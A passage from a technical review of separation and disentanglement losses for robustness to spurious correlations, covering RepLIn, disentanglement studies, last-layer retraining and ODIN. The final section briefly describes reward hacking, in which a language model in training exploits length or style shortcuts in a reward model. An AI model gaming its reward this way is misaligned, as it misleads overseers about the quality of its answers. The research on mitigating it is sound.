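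The choice of validation data also matters. In the validation set for the {0.7, 0.9} graphs, the shortcut and the causal piece both had a strength of 0.7, so validation accuracy could not distinguish a model that used only the causal piece from one that used only the shortcut. In GOOD's test on molecules, where the relation between size and label changed, ordinary training scored 44.8 when Gui and colleagues chose the model using validation data from the training source and 63.3 when they used shifted validation data. That improvement is twice DIR's gain in the same test.

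Giving every method identical settings can be unfair too. *A Recipe for Causal Graph Regression* (2025) reports using the same architecture and hyperparameters for all methods to predict a molecular property. When the test molecules differed in size from the training molecules, the penalty of Arjovsky and colleagues increased the error from 0.23 to 0.58. In GOOD's version of the test, the penalty left the error at 0.24. A loss weight that suits one method may work badly for another, though the network and other training details could also explain the difference.

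Some comparisons may not retrain the baselines. In the paper that introduced CAL+, the results for ordinary training on molecules, digits and synthetic graphs exactly match those of Gui and colleagues. The baseline results were probably copied from their benchmark, in which case the baselines did not receive the tuning that CAL+ did.

With three or five seeds, a real difference can be hard to detect. CAL's standard deviation of 8.6 points on {0.8, 0.7} implies a standard error of 3.8 points for the mean of five runs. A gap of two or three points between CAL and another method could easily reverse if the experiment were repeated.

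Accuracy does not show whether a method found the causal features. Nobody has labelled them for the drug datasets, so a better score there could come from a more useful shortcut or from less overfitting. Researchers can check on synthetic graphs, where they know which edges determine the label. Qiu and colleagues checked the selected edges on Motif, a synthetic dataset in which a small shape attached to a larger base determines the label. IDG reached 82.5% accuracy when the base changed, compared with 63.8% for ordinary training, but the edges it selected included only 44% of the causal ones.

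## Experiments with real interventional data

The methods compared so far learn from examples in which nobody intervened, so a dependence penalty pushes features toward independence even though they really are correlated. An intervention removes this conflict because setting a variable at random makes it independent of its usual causes, so the features that represent it should also be independent of the features that represent those causes. *Incorporating Interventional Independence Improves Robustness against Interventional Distributional Shift* (Sreekumar and Boddeti, 2025) presents RepLIn, a method that uses this independence by applying a dependence penalty only to the interventional training examples.

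RepLIn needs more information than Causal Attention Learning (CAL) does. Someone must label both variables, mark which examples come from an intervention, and know which variable the intervention changed and what normally causes that variable.

### The Windmill data

Each example in Windmill, the main synthetic dataset, is a point in the plane with two binary labels, A and B. A determines which blades of a windmill-shaped pattern the point lies on, and B determines whether it lies near the centre or further out. Because the blades bend, a classifier needs a complicated boundary to predict A but only a circle to predict B.

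In the observational examples, A causes B, so distance from the centre also predicts A and can serve as a shortcut. In the interventional examples, a coin flip sets B, so distance carries no information about A. The model has a separate encoder for each label, with features F_A and F_B and a classifier on top of each. The main test is how well the model predicts A when B is random.

Sreekumar and Boddeti first trained many ordinary networks of different depths, widths and training lengths. For each one, they measured the relative drop in accuracy between observational and interventional test examples, and the dependence between F_A and F_B on the interventional examples. Every network with a large drop also had strongly dependent features. The rank correlation between drop and dependence was 0.81 when they measured dependence with normalised HSIC, and 0.75 with another measure. But some networks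 with dependent features had no large drop, perhaps because their classifiers made little use of the shared information.

A correlation across networks does not show that removing the dependence would remove the drop. To examine that, they turned to a linear model.

### Two ways to satisfy the penalty

The linear model receives two noisy signals, X_A from A and X_B from B. B equals wA in observational examples and is independent of A in interventional examples, which make up a share β of the training data. The model predicts A as ψ₁X_A + ψ₂X_B, and it is robust if ψ₂ = 0.

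Suppose that w = 1 and that A, B and both noise terms have variance 1. The error in predicting A from interventional examples is then

E = (1 − ψ₁)² + ψ₁² + 2ψ₂²

The best robust model has an error of 0.50. Ordinary training on the mixed data instead gives

ψ₂ = (1 − β) / (4 − (1 − β)²)

which is zero only if every example is interventional. With 1% interventional data, ψ₂ is 0.33 and the error is 0.77. With 50%, ψ₂ is still 0.13 and the error is 0.54. Adding interventional examples therefore weakens the shortcut without eliminating it.

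The penalty discourages correlation between F_A and F_B on the interventional examples. Constant features incur no penalty, but they predict badly. Two useful solutions also have zero penalty. In the intended one, F_A depends only on X_A and F_B only on X_B. In the other, the features are swapped, so the model predicts A from X_B and B from X_A. Only the prediction error can favor one of these solutions over the other.

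In the example, the combined training error for A and B is 1 for the intended solution and 2 − (1 − β)² for the swapped one. The two errors are equal without interventional data (β = 0). The swapped solution's error rises to 1.02 at β = 1% and 1.75 at β = 50%, because the signals it uses are useless whenever someone has intervened.

Proposition 1 in the paper gives a share of interventional data that guarantees the intended solution a lower training error. The share must meet two conditions:

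β ≥ 1 − 1/|w|

β ≥ min( V_A / (2V_B + V_A), V_U / (a²w²V_A) )

V_A is the variance of A, V_B is the variance of B after the intervention, V_U is the variance of the noise in X_A, and a is the coefficient of A in X_A. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since they require β to be at least one third in the example, where any value above zero is enough.

A tiny share of interventional data is not always enough. Let w = 2, let the noise in X_A have variance 0.1 and the noise in X_B variance 4, and let B have variance 4 after the intervention. X_A is then a much less noisy guide to B than X_B is. With 1% interventional data, the swapped solution has a training error of 0.95 and the intended one has 2.09. The intended solution has the lower error only when β, the interventional share, exceeds about 16%, and Proposition 1 guarantees this result once β reaches 50%. In 5,000 simulations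 with randomly chosen coefficients, Sreekumar and Boddeti found that the swapped solution had the higher error on average at every β, though the gap narrowed as β approached zero.

### The loss and its two weights

RepLIn minimises

L = L_pred + λ_dep L_dep + λ_self L_self

L_pred is the ordinary prediction loss. For one cause and one effect, the other two terms are

L_dep = NHSIC(F_A, F_B), on interventional examples only

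L_self = 1 − [NHSIC(F_A, A) + NHSIC(F_B, B)] / 4, on all examples

where NHSIC is the normalised HSIC. L_dep removes shared information, but a network can lower it by filling its features with irrelevant information. L_self counters this by rewarding each feature for its dependence on its own label.

The two terms can conflict because B contains information about A in the observational data, so L_self can reward F_A for storing the shortcut. The paper examines the balance between the terms on a linear problem in which B predicts A more precisely than A's own noisy signal does, using 27,748 random pairs of weights.

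Raising λ_dep from 0.001 to 1 while λ_self stayed at 0.001 reduced the dependence between the features, but the interventional error fell only from 1.89 to 1.76. A has variance 1 in this problem, so always predicting its mean would give an error of 1. Raising λ_self alone reduced both the dependence and the gap between observational and interventional error, but it increased the observational error. The lowest interventional error was 0.4, which occurred in a narrow range of weights. The paper's calculated error for a fully robust model is 0.25.

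With λ_dep fixed at its best value, the interventional error fell and then rose again as λ_self increased. The dependence between the features stayed close to zero throughout. So models with measured dependence near zero can have quite different levels of robustness, even when the penalty uses the right examples.

Timing matters here, as it did for swapping in Lee and colleagues' work. On Windmill, Sreekumar and Boddeti keep λ_dep at zero for the first two thirds of training, then raise it gradually.

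### How much interventional data the method needs

The Windmill experiments use 40,000 training points. The table gives percent accuracy in predicting A on interventional test examples, averaged over five seeds. "Resampled" means training draws the rarer kind of example more often.

| Method | 50% interventional | 10% | 5% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 76.87 | 62.78 | 59.52 | 60.15 |
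| Ordinary training, resampled | 73.70 | 73.62 | 71.03 | 70.20 |
| GroupDRO | 80.10 | 80.35 | 77.40 | 71.86 |
| RepLIn | 87.94 | 83.23 | 73.63 | 67.52 |
| RepLIn, resampled | 88.46 | 87.91 | 86.38 | 78.41 |

At 50%, RepLIn beats ordinary training by 11 points and GroupDRO by 8. Its observational accuracy is also higher than that of ordinary training, at 95.2% compared with 93.9%. F_A also contains less information about B. With A held fixed, the distributions of F_A for the two values of B differ by 0.17 on a standard measure of divergence, compared with 0.48 for ordinary training.

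Part of the gap may come from the architecture. The encoders in ordinary training produce one number, while RepLIn's produce two, because the researchers found it hard to enforce independence between one-dimensional features.

RepLIn's project page describes the method as especially useful when interventional examples are very few. The table supports this only for the resampled version. When 1% of examples are interventional, plain RepLIn scores below resampled ordinary training. A batch of 1,000 points then contains about ten interventional examples, which is very few for estimating dependence. Resampling raises RepLIn to 78.41%, eight points above resampled ordinary training and 4.5 points above the best rival method. At shares from 5% to 50%, its lead over resampled ordinary training is 14 to 17 points, so the benefit is smaller when interventional data are scarcest.

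It shrinks much sooner in a larger causal graph. In this graph, A and B are independent binary variables that cause three others: C is "A or B", D is "A and B", and E is "C and not B". The researchers intervened on C, D and E separately and tested how well the model still predicted A and B, giving six results for each share of interventional data. Both methods used resampling.

| Interventional share | Change in accuracy from RepLIn, in points | Results that improved |
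|---|---|---|
| 50% | +6.8 to +15.8 | 6 of 6 |
| 30% | +0.7 to +2.9 | 6 of 6 |
| 10% | −1.8 to +1.0 | 1 of 6 |
| 5% | −1.9 to +0.3 | 2 of 6 |

Most of the gain is gone at 30%, and at 10% the penalty slightly hurts more often than it helps. Each kind of intervention supplies only part of the interventional data, and each training batch enforces independence for at most one of them. This may explain why five variables need more interventional data than two do.

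### Faces and online comments

The experiments on photographs and text simulate the intervention by selecting examples. For the face photographs, the researchers drew a value for smiling, then drew a gender with a probability that depended on that value, and picked a photograph with both labels. For the "interventional" set, they drew gender independently of smiling. Selecting photographs doesn't change the people in them, so other features, such as hair, may still be related to both labels.

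For online comments, the label was toxicity and the related attribute was whether a comment mentioned women. The two always agreed in the observational examples and were independent in the interventional ones. Each table cell gives the accuracy of resampled ordinary training and then that of resampled RepLIn.

| Interventional share | Faces, interventional | Faces, observational | Comments, interventional | Comments, observational |
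|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 81.09 → 81.97 | 91.38 → 86.02 | 74.51 → 75.30 | 81.26 → 79.27 |
| 10% | 76.63 → 78.56 | 90.57 → 87.67 | 72.03 → 72.00 | 79.78 → 77.65 |
| 5% | 73.42 → 75.77 | 91.82 → 89.83 | 71.78 → 71.70 | 79.97 → 77.84 |

Sreekumar and Boddeti emphasise the relative drop from observational to interventional accuracy, which RepLIn reduces by 4 to 7 percentage points on faces. This measure overstates the method's benefit. At 50%, the relative drop shrinks from 11.3% to 4.7%, mostly because observational accuracy falls by more than five points, while interventional accuracy rises by less than one point. On comments, interventional accuracy rises by less than one point at 50% and does not improve at 10% or 5%.

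For faces, adding interventional data helped much more than the penalty did. Raising its share from 5% to 50% increased the interventional accuracy of ordinary training with resampling by 7.7 points, while the penalty added between 0.9 and 2.4 points at the shares in the table. *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them* (2023), an earlier paper by the same two researchers, also found that models relied less on spurious features as the amount of interventional data grew, regardless of model size.

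### The same penalty on observational data

These experiments compare models trained with and without a dependence penalty when both have access to interventional data. The penalty can improve on interventional data alone, by a wide margin on Windmill and a narrow one on photographs. The experiments don't include a model with the same penalty applied to observational examples, which is closer to what most separation losses do.

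The linear example suggests that the penalty could help or hurt when all the training data are observational, with A = B. If the penalty requires the two predictions to be uncorrelated, many solutions have the same combined training error, 1.33. One of them predicts A mostly from X_A, with a small negative weight on X_B, and has an interventional error of 0.53. Another, with the roles of X_A and X_B swapped, has an interventional error of 1.69. Nothing in the training data favours the better solution. Ordinary training on the same data gives an interventional error of 0.78.

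The most direct comparison is the linear calculation by Funke and colleagues, in which an independence penalty on correlated data made predictions worse after the shift and a conditional penalty made them better. Like the conditional penalty, RepLIn penalizes dependence only where the true variables are independent. RepLIn gets those cases from an intervention, while the conditional penalty gets them by grouping examples that share a label.

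*Conditional Mutual Information for Disentangled Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) applies the conditional version to agents that learn to act from images. The paper argues that earlier separation methods for such agents are inadequate because they assume that features are independent. Adding its penalty to an existing algorithm improved training, as well as performance after the correlations changed. This supports choosing the right kind of independence, but it does not isolate the effect of an unconditional penalty on RepLIn's data.

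RepLIn needs interventional data, which limits where it can replace the conditional approach. Sreekumar and Boddeti note that such data are hard to obtain in drug testing and autonomous driving, and suggest using generative models to produce them. They also expect some benefit from imperfect interventions, which weaken the link between a variable and its causes without cutting it. But the penalty would then require full independence between variables that are still somewhat dependent, so the problem with observational data would return in a milder form.

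### Edited examples in place of interventions

Several recent methods edit inputs to approximate the missing interventions, and some need no separation loss. *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations* (2025) makes small changes to images that keep them realistic but lead a classifier to choose another class, then trains a new model on the changed images with that class as the label. On the Waterbirds images, the new model's worst-group accuracy was 12% higher than that of standard training. Plausibility mattered, because training on ordinary adversarial perturbations, which need not look realistic, did much less to remove the spurious correlation.

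*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Causal Logit Perturbation* (2025) separates causal from trivial features by editing the images. A "factual" edit keeps the foreground and the label but replaces the background. A "counterfactual" edit removes the foreground, keeps the background and changes the label. The edited images are used to train a small network that adjusts the main classifier's outputs before the loss is calculated. The separation comes from human knowledge of which part of the image is causal.

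Other work uses a learned separation to produce the edits. *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (2026) presents DiDAE, which finds separate components in a pretrained vision model's representation, and investigates two ways of using them. One is projection, which deletes the direction of an unwanted component from the representation. The other changes a component, generates the corresponding image, has a teacher label it and retrains the classifier on it. Projection relies on separation alone, while the second method also intervenes on the input, so comparing the two is close to the comparison that most ablations of CAL lack.

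Labelling is a large part of the work in the second approach. With N components, M classifiers and K edited images per component, a human teacher has to make N × M × K judgements. DiDAE can group the edits by component, which reduces the number to N. For 50 components, four classifiers and ten images each, that is 50 judgements instead of 2,000. According to *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026), slow image generation and poor image quality had previously held back this kind of retraining.

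An edit can also change more than its designer intended. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) uses a language model to rewrite answers so that they differ in one causal attribute. The paper acknowledges that the rewriting may also alter spurious attributes, so it adds pairs of answers that differ only in ways irrelevant to the question and labels each pair a tie.

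## Measurements of disentanglement and robustness in trained models

Researchers can also study separation by scoring many trained models on how well they keep features apart, then checking whether the higher-scoring models perform better on new data. Most such studies come from research on disentanglement, which tries to give each factor of variation in the data, such as an object's size or colour, its own entry in the representation. They mostly use simulated images, for which the researchers know the true value of every factor.

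### Separating factors without labels

The usual model is a variational autoencoder (VAE). Its encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, called the code, and its decoder reconstructs the image from that code. Training uses no labels. Extra loss terms push the entries of the code towards independence, in the hope that each entry will hold one factor.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that this cannot work without further assumptions about the models and the data. Suppose size and brightness are independent, normally distributed factors z₁ and z₂ with variance 1. Mix them as follows:

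u₁ = (z₁ + z₂) / √2

u₂ = (z₁ − z₂) / √2

The new variables are also independent and normal with variance 1, and a decoder that undoes the mixing produces the same images from them. The images and an independence penalty are therefore not enough to distinguish the true factors from the mixtures. The theorem shows that infinitely many such mixtures exist for any independent factors with a continuous distribution.

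Locatello and colleagues then trained more than 12,000 models, using six objectives, six penalty strengths, 50 random seeds and seven datasets. They computed six disentanglement scores, two of which come up often in later work. DCI disentanglement measures whether each entry of the code matters for predicting only one factor, using a predictor trained for each factor. With two factors, an entry scores 1 if all its importance is on one factor, 0.53 if the split is 90/10 and 0 if it is even. The mutual information gap (MIG) is the difference in how much information the two most informative entries carry about a factor, as a share of the factor's total uncertainty.

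The choice of objective explained 37% of the variance in the scores on average. Objective and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed. With a favorable seed, a model trained at a poor penalty strength often beat one trained at a good penalty strength with an unfavorable seed. Settings that scored well on one dataset helped little on another. When the researchers changed both the dataset and the score, the transferred settings matched or beat a randomly chosen model in only 54.9% of trials.

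A VAE encoder outputs a mean and a variance for each entry, and the decoder receives a random sample from that distribution. Stronger penalties generally made the sampled entries less dependent on each other but made the means more dependent, and researchers normally use the means rather than the samples as the representation. The exception was an objective that penalises correlation between the means directly.

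The study tested whether disentangled models need fewer labels, not whether they are robust to new data. It compared accuracy after training a predictor on 100 labelled examples with accuracy after 10,000, and found no reliable benefit. Locatello and colleagues warn that few of their models were well disentangled, so better disentangled models might still show a benefit. An extended version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that which models count as disentangled can depend on the score used.

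### When the factors are correlated

These experiments used independent factors, but a shortcut is correlated with the causal feature by definition. Correlation also affects the scores. In the 90/80 example, a perfect split stores the nitro group in one entry and the rings in another, but the ring entry still carries 0.17 bits about the nitro group, so the MIG is 0.83 instead of 1.

Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, trained 4,260 models on images with one deliberately correlated pair of factors, such as object size and viewing angle. They scored how hard each pair of factors was to separate in the learned representation, with higher scores meaning more entanglement. Each cell gives the mean score of the correlated pair, then the median score of the other pairs.

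| Images and correlated pair | Strong correlation | Medium | Weak | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D, object size and viewing angle | 0.38, 0.09 | 0.26, 0.09 | 0.13, 0.09 | 0.08, 0.08 |
| dSprites, orientation and horizontal position | 0.17, 0.13 | 0.16, 0.13 | 0.14, 0.13 | 0.11, 0.13 |
| MPI3D, two joint movements of a robot arm | 0.20, 0.16 | 0.19, 0.16 | 0.17, 0.15 | 0.16, 0.15 |

The effect is large in Shapes3D and small in the other two. Träuble and colleagues also prove that the objective favours entanglement here. A VAE models the entries of its code as independent, so a perfectly disentangled VAE would generate every combination of size and angle, including those that almost never occur in the training data. It would therefore fit the data worse than a model that mixes the two factors.

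Still, entanglement did not prevent generalisation in the model examined most closely. That model mixed size and angle across two entries of its code, yet it could reconstruct large objects at small angles, a combination with zero probability in training. The two entries formed a regular grid that extended beyond the training data. The code therefore contained enough information to describe new combinations, but a classifier trained on correlated data could still use it badly.

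A little supervision undid much of the damage. Fitting a linear correction to 100 labelled examples lowered the strong-correlation score in Shapes3D from 0.38 to 0.17, while 10,000 labels lowered it only to 0.15. Training on pairs of images that differed in a single factor often gave perfect DCI scores, even though the correlation remained in the pairs.

### New combinations and new settings

Other researchers tested generalisation more systematically and reached conflicting conclusions. In *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021) removed combinations of factors from two sets of images and tested whether VAEs could reconstruct images with those combinations. One set, dSprites, varies five properties of a flat object (shape, size, rotation, and horizontal and vertical position). The other varies six properties of a three-dimensional scene. They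 scored disentanglement with a version of DCI.

In the easiest test, the training data left out only one narrow combination, such as small ellipses at certain angles in one corner. All the models succeeded, whatever their disentanglement score. In a harder test, the training images included squares on the left and other shapes on the right, but never squares on the right, and all the models failed. The entangled models tended to draw a blob in the correct place, while the more disentangled ones drew the most similar shape that had appeared there in training. The models also failed when they had to draw objects at positions outside the training range.

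Montero and colleagues then removed the encoder and gave a decoder the true factor values, which are perfectly disentangled. The decoder also failed the harder test, so a network can receive completely separate features and still be unable to combine them in a new way. This does not show that separation is useless for classification. To draw a square on the right, the decoder must combine shape with position, which a classifier that reads only the shape entry never has to do. The classifier would still need an encoder that recognises squares in new positions.

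*Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain* (2021) also reaches a negative conclusion. More recent work uses different models, but the overall picture has changed less. *Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation* (2024) tests models that represent each object separately, and reports that one of them could reconstruct unfamiliar shapes after training on a new dataset. According to *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026), how disentanglement relates to generalisation to new combinations remains unclear, especially when factors interact.

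The most favourable result comes from *On the Transfer of Disentangled Representations in Realistic Settings*, in which Dittadi, Träuble and colleagues (2020) simulated a robot finger pushing a cube. Seven factors varied: the finger's three joints and the cube's two position coordinates, rotation and colour. They trained 1,080 VAEs, half of them with added image noise, and trained separate predictors to recover the factors from each VAE's code. Disentanglement was high only in models trained on pairs of images that differed in one factor, and 29% of those models had a DCI score above 99%.

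Dittadi and colleagues changed the cube's colour or replaced the simulation with photographs of a real robot. In some tests only the predictor had not seen the new colours, and in others the encoder had not seen them either. They measured the average error on every factor except colour and found that disentanglement predicted performance on the new data well.

Their result differs from Montero and colleagues' partly because the task is easier to solve with separate features. In one test, the predictor was trained only on red cubes and then had to locate cubes of seven other colours. If colour has its own entry in the code, that entry hardly varies during training, so a predictor built from decision trees gains almost nothing by using it. Changing the colour then does not affect the entries the predictor does use. The same argument does not apply to a shortcut, because if colour had predicted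 the cube's position in the training data, the trees would have used the colour entry, however well separated it was. In the terms of the graph benchmark GOOD, the result is evidence about covariate shift and not about concept shift.

### Retraining only the last layer

Studies of models trained on shortcuts address concept shift more directly, as did the Windmill experiments, which linked large drops in accuracy to dependent features. Another approach keeps the features fixed and changes only the classifier that uses them.

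Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), introduced by Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson in 2022, takes a normally trained network, freezes every layer except the last, and retrains that layer on a small balanced dataset in which the trivial feature carries no information about the label. As with recombination, the shortcut no longer helps the classifier, but DFR uses real examples with their own labels.

The last layer can only combine features that the network already computes. DFR's success therefore implies that ordinary training often learns the causal features but gives them too little weight. That would make a separation loss unnecessary in many cases, if balanced data are available.

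Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, compared DFR with other methods on six image datasets. The figures below are percent accuracies on images that break the shortcut, averaged over three seeds. The networks started from random weights, and the data for ordinary training also included the balanced images. The last column is their own method, DAR.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | GroupDRO | DFR | DAR |
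|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominoes | 67.5 | 78.9 | 75.6 | 79.0 |
| Spawrious | 89.2 | 95.0 | 94.6 | 98.6 |
| Waterbirds | 67.4 | 76.7 | 73.3 | 74.6 |
| SpuCo Animals | 39.8 | 65.3 | 63.2 | 67.1 |
| CelebA | 90.8 | 95.0 | 96.2 | 97.4 |
| UrbanCars | 73.0 | 82.2 | 87.1 | 89.7 |

DFR improved on ordinary training in every case, by 5 to 23 points, without changing the features. On two of the datasets it also beat GroupDRO, which adjusts the whole network but needs a label for the trivial feature of every image.

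### How completely last-layer retraining removes a shortcut

A model can be more accurate and still use the shortcut. Chew and Wang measured this reliance with the Dominoes dataset, where each image joins a handwritten digit to a photograph of an object, so it is easy to replace one half and leave the other unchanged. The object determines the label, and the digit usually agrees with it.

Let E_core be the total change in the model's outputs when the object is replaced by one from another image, and let E_spu be the change when the digit is replaced. Their score, the Core Effect Percentage (CEP), is

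CEP = average of E_core / (E_core + E_spu) × 100%

If changing the object shifts the outputs by 1.4 in total and changing the digit shifts them by 0.6, the score for that image is 70%. A score of 100% would mean that the digit has no effect.

| Model | CEP of the predictions |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training, digits unrelated to the label | 95.6% |
| Ordinary training, with the shortcut | 69.9% |
| DFR | 81.6% |
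| DFR with an additional layer | 83.0% |
| DFR, also retraining the last convolutional layer | 85.7% |
| DAR | 95.2% |
| DAR, retrained to predict the digit | 6.1% |

The first row is a better target than 100% because it shows the score of a network whose training never rewarded using the digit. By that standard, DFR removed slightly less than half of the excess reliance on the shortcut, but it achieved about 70% of DAR's accuracy gain on images where the shortcut fails, so reliance and accuracy do not change proportionally.

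Chew and Wang attribute the remaining reliance to entangled features. A convolutional network produces a set of feature maps, each recording how strongly the network detects one pattern at every location in the image. They found that most maps responded to both the object and the digit, but at different locations. A standard step called global average pooling then averages each map into one number, so DFR receives only averages that combine the two responses.

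A linear layer can sometimes separate the causal signal even when the features are mixed. Suppose one feature is a + b and another is a − b, where a comes from the object and b from the digit. Each feature is equally sensitive to a and b, but their sum is 2a, which does not depend on the digit. High entanglement in individual features therefore does not prove that DFR will fail.

The experiments give stronger support to Chew and Wang's explanation. DAR replaces the average over locations with a learned weighting and retrains that weighting together with the last layer. It reached 95.2%, whereas retraining a convolutional layer reached 85.7% despite using more trainable parameters. On coloured digits, where colour and shape occupy the same pixels, DAR did about as well as DFR, as expected if DAR's advantage comes from choosing locations.

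DAR has no separation loss either. Its balanced data determine what it keeps, and when the labels are digits, the same mechanism keeps the digit instead. Causal Attention Learning also weights different parts of a graph before pooling them, but it has to learn those weights from data that still contain the shortcut.

### Separate features that still carry a shortcut

*Deep Attention Reweighting* suggests that better separated features make a shortcut easier to remove, but removal also needs balanced data. Vlontzos, Papanastasiou and colleagues (2026), in *Entangled by Design*, examined what happens when the features are separate from the start. They studied in-context learners, which predict new cases from a table of labelled examples without changing their weights.

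Each example contains a causal signal C and a spurious signal S in different columns. C might be a patient's health and S an error in one hospital's equipment, which predicts recovery only because patient demographics influence both. The measure of reliance is the causal sensitivity ratio (CSR), the average change in the prediction after swapping S divided by the average change after swapping C. For a linear learner with one column of each kind, both with variance 1, they derive

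CSR = α² / (α² + λ) × ρ_S / ρ_C × (1 + λ)κ

Here ρ_S and ρ_C are the covariances of the two signals with the outcome, α is the scale of S in the table, and λ is the strength of a penalty on large coefficients. The constant κ reflects how much the signals change in the swap and was about 1.52 in the experiments. If α is 1 and the signals predict the outcome equally well, the CSR is about 1.52, so the prediction reacts more to the equipment error than to the patient's health. The CSR is zero only if the spurious signal has no covariance with the outcome in the examples.

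In simulations, the ratio ρ_S / ρ_C correlated with the measured CSR at 0.997 for the linear learner and 0.979 for TabPFN, a large pretrained network for tabular data. Providing more examples did not help, and when the spurious signal was strong, it increased reliance on that signal by up to 1.74 times because the learner became more certain of the pattern in its data.

Vlontzos and colleagues then swapped the spurious signals between examples while keeping the labels, which is recombination with an almost ideal split. The CSR fell by 74% for the linear learner and by 98.8% for TabPFN. TabPFN also became 8.4 times as sensitive to the causal signal, so it had not just stopped reacting to its input. In these simulated data, where the researchers know both signals, separation alone left the shortcut in use and recombination removed most of it. Most ablations leave open which of the two steps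 reduces reliance on the shortcut.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, trained models that control a robot from camera images and written instructions. During training, the camera always showed one group of tasks from the left and another from the right. When the researchers swapped the views, the basic model never completed the assigned task and often carried out one it associated with the view. Their method, DILL, raised success from 0 to 0.58 without anyone specifying which features were causal and which were trivial.

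DILL trains one encoder to give matching outputs for the same recording under different visual conditions, and another to match different recordings under the same condition. A further loss discourages correlation between the two outputs. In a separate test with altered cameras, lighting, backgrounds and image noise, DILL succeeded in 69.1% of attempts, compared with 38.2% for a basic model trained on the same altered recordings, so extra data alone did not account for the gain. But DILL also learns to predict future states, and its encoders depend on pairs that differ only in appearance, so the result does not show how much of the gain came from the separation loss.

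### What probes and attention maps can miss

Researchers often check a split by training a probe to read a feature from the frozen representation. As with adversarial removal, a weak probe can miss a feature that is present. A successful probe is also weak evidence of separation, because in the mixed code u₁ and u₂, a linear probe can recover z₁ perfectly from the two entries together even though neither holds z₁ alone.

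Correlation between features can also look like leakage. If the trivial part contained only the rings, a probe for the nitro group would still be right in 74% of training molecules, because the two features agree that often. Someone who treated this as leakage and removed everything the probe could use would remove the rings.

Removing a shortcut with a probe can damage the causal feature in the same way. Suppose both features are coded as +1 or −1, and the representation stores the nitro group exactly but the rings with noise of variance 1. The best linear probe for rings puts a weight of 0.43 on the ring entry and 0.27 on the nitro entry, because the nitro entry helps compensate for the noise. Deleting the direction this probe uses also deletes part of the nitro group. The table shows how much of each feature's variance a new linear probe can explain.

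| Representation | Rings | Nitro group |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 57% | 100% |
| After deleting the probe's direction | 2% | 42% |
| After deleting only the ring entry | 23% | 100% |

The designer wants the result in the third row, whose 23% comes entirely from the correlation between the nitro group and the rings. The second row looks like the better removal on the ring probe alone, but it has lost more than half of the causal feature.

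Attention maps show where a model assigns weight, but not which property it uses there. A map that highlights a coloured digit looks the same whether the model uses the digit's shape or its colour. In graph networks and deep image networks, the vector at one location may also contain information from its neighbours, so a model may still use the background even when it assigns little weight there. Conversely, the graph method IDG did well on shifted data even though it missed more than half of the causal edges.

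Swapping parts of the input, as the CEP and CSR do, is a more direct test of what the model uses. But it requires knowing beforehand which part is causal, and the two parts must be separable in the input. Vlontzos and colleagues prove that the CSR is uninformative for a linear model whose only input is the number C + αS. The model's weight on that number cancels out of the ratio, so the CSR is the same whatever the model has learned.

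Funke and colleagues avoid these problems by measuring disentanglement as accuracy after a change in correlation. This is a sensible test of a finished model, but it cannot show whether separation leads to robustness, because it defines separation in terms of robustness. They therefore also computed standard disentanglement scores on uncorrelated data. Models trained with their conditional penalty scored better on many of these and were also more robust.

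## Separation losses in reward models for language models

A reward model scores the answers a language model writes. Developers train it on pairs of answers in which people marked the one they preferred, then use its scores to train the language model by reinforcement learning. If people tended to prefer longer or more flattering answers, the reward model may learn to score such answers higher whatever their content.

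In a reward model, quality is the causal feature, and length or style is the trivial one. Shortcuts are more dangerous here than in a classifier because the language model in training, called the policy, keeps writing new answers and is trained to raise its score. It can therefore find and exploit a shortcut in the reward model, which researchers call reward hacking.

For a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l to the same prompt, the usual training loss is

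L_rank = −ln σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l))

where r is the score and σ is the logistic function, which turns the difference in scores into a probability. A lead of one point means that the model gives the preferred answer a 73% chance of being preferred. If preferred answers are usually longer, a score that rises with length lowers this loss.

### One head for quality and one for length

*ODIN* (2024) introduced a reward model of the same name that separates length from quality. A language model turns the prompt and answer into one feature vector. From this vector, one linear head with weights W_Q computes a quality score r_Q, and another with weights W_L computes a length score r_L.

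The ranking loss uses the sum of the two scores, r = r_Q + r_L, so together the heads have to account for the human preferences, including any preference for length. A length loss then divides the work between them:

L_len = |ρ(r_Q, length)| − ρ(r_L, length)

Here ρ is the correlation across the answers in a batch, and length is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words). The loss reaches its minimum of −1 when the quality score is uncorrelated with length and the length score follows it perfectly. An orthogonality term pushes the weights of the two heads apart:

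L_orth = |W_Q · W_L|

The full objective is

L = L_rank + λ_L [L_len(preferred answers) + L_len(rejected answers)] + λ_O L_orth

The researchers set both λ_L and λ_O to 1 and report that this worked well without much tuning. A quality head with zero weights would satisfy both added terms, so they fix the magnitude of each head's weights. After training, they discard the length head and use only r_Q in reinforcement learning.

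Length can be measured directly by counting tokens, so the loss determines which head learns length and which learns quality. L_len is −1 when the length head tracks length perfectly and the quality head does not track it at all, and 1 when the roles are reversed. Causal Attention Learning has no comparable term because nobody specifies which feature is trivial.

### What ODIN removed and what it kept

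ODIN was trained on 22,065 comparisons from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations with human ratings. The table gives the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between score and length, and the percentage of test pairs in which the model scored the preferred answer higher.

| Reward model | Correlation with length | All pairs | Preferred answer longer | Rejected answer longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
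| Ordinary | 0.42 | 70.1 | 86.8 | 39.3 |
| ODIN without orthogonality | −0.04 | 70.1 | 83.3 | 44.8 |
| ODIN | 0.01 | 69.2 | 82.4 | 45.4 |

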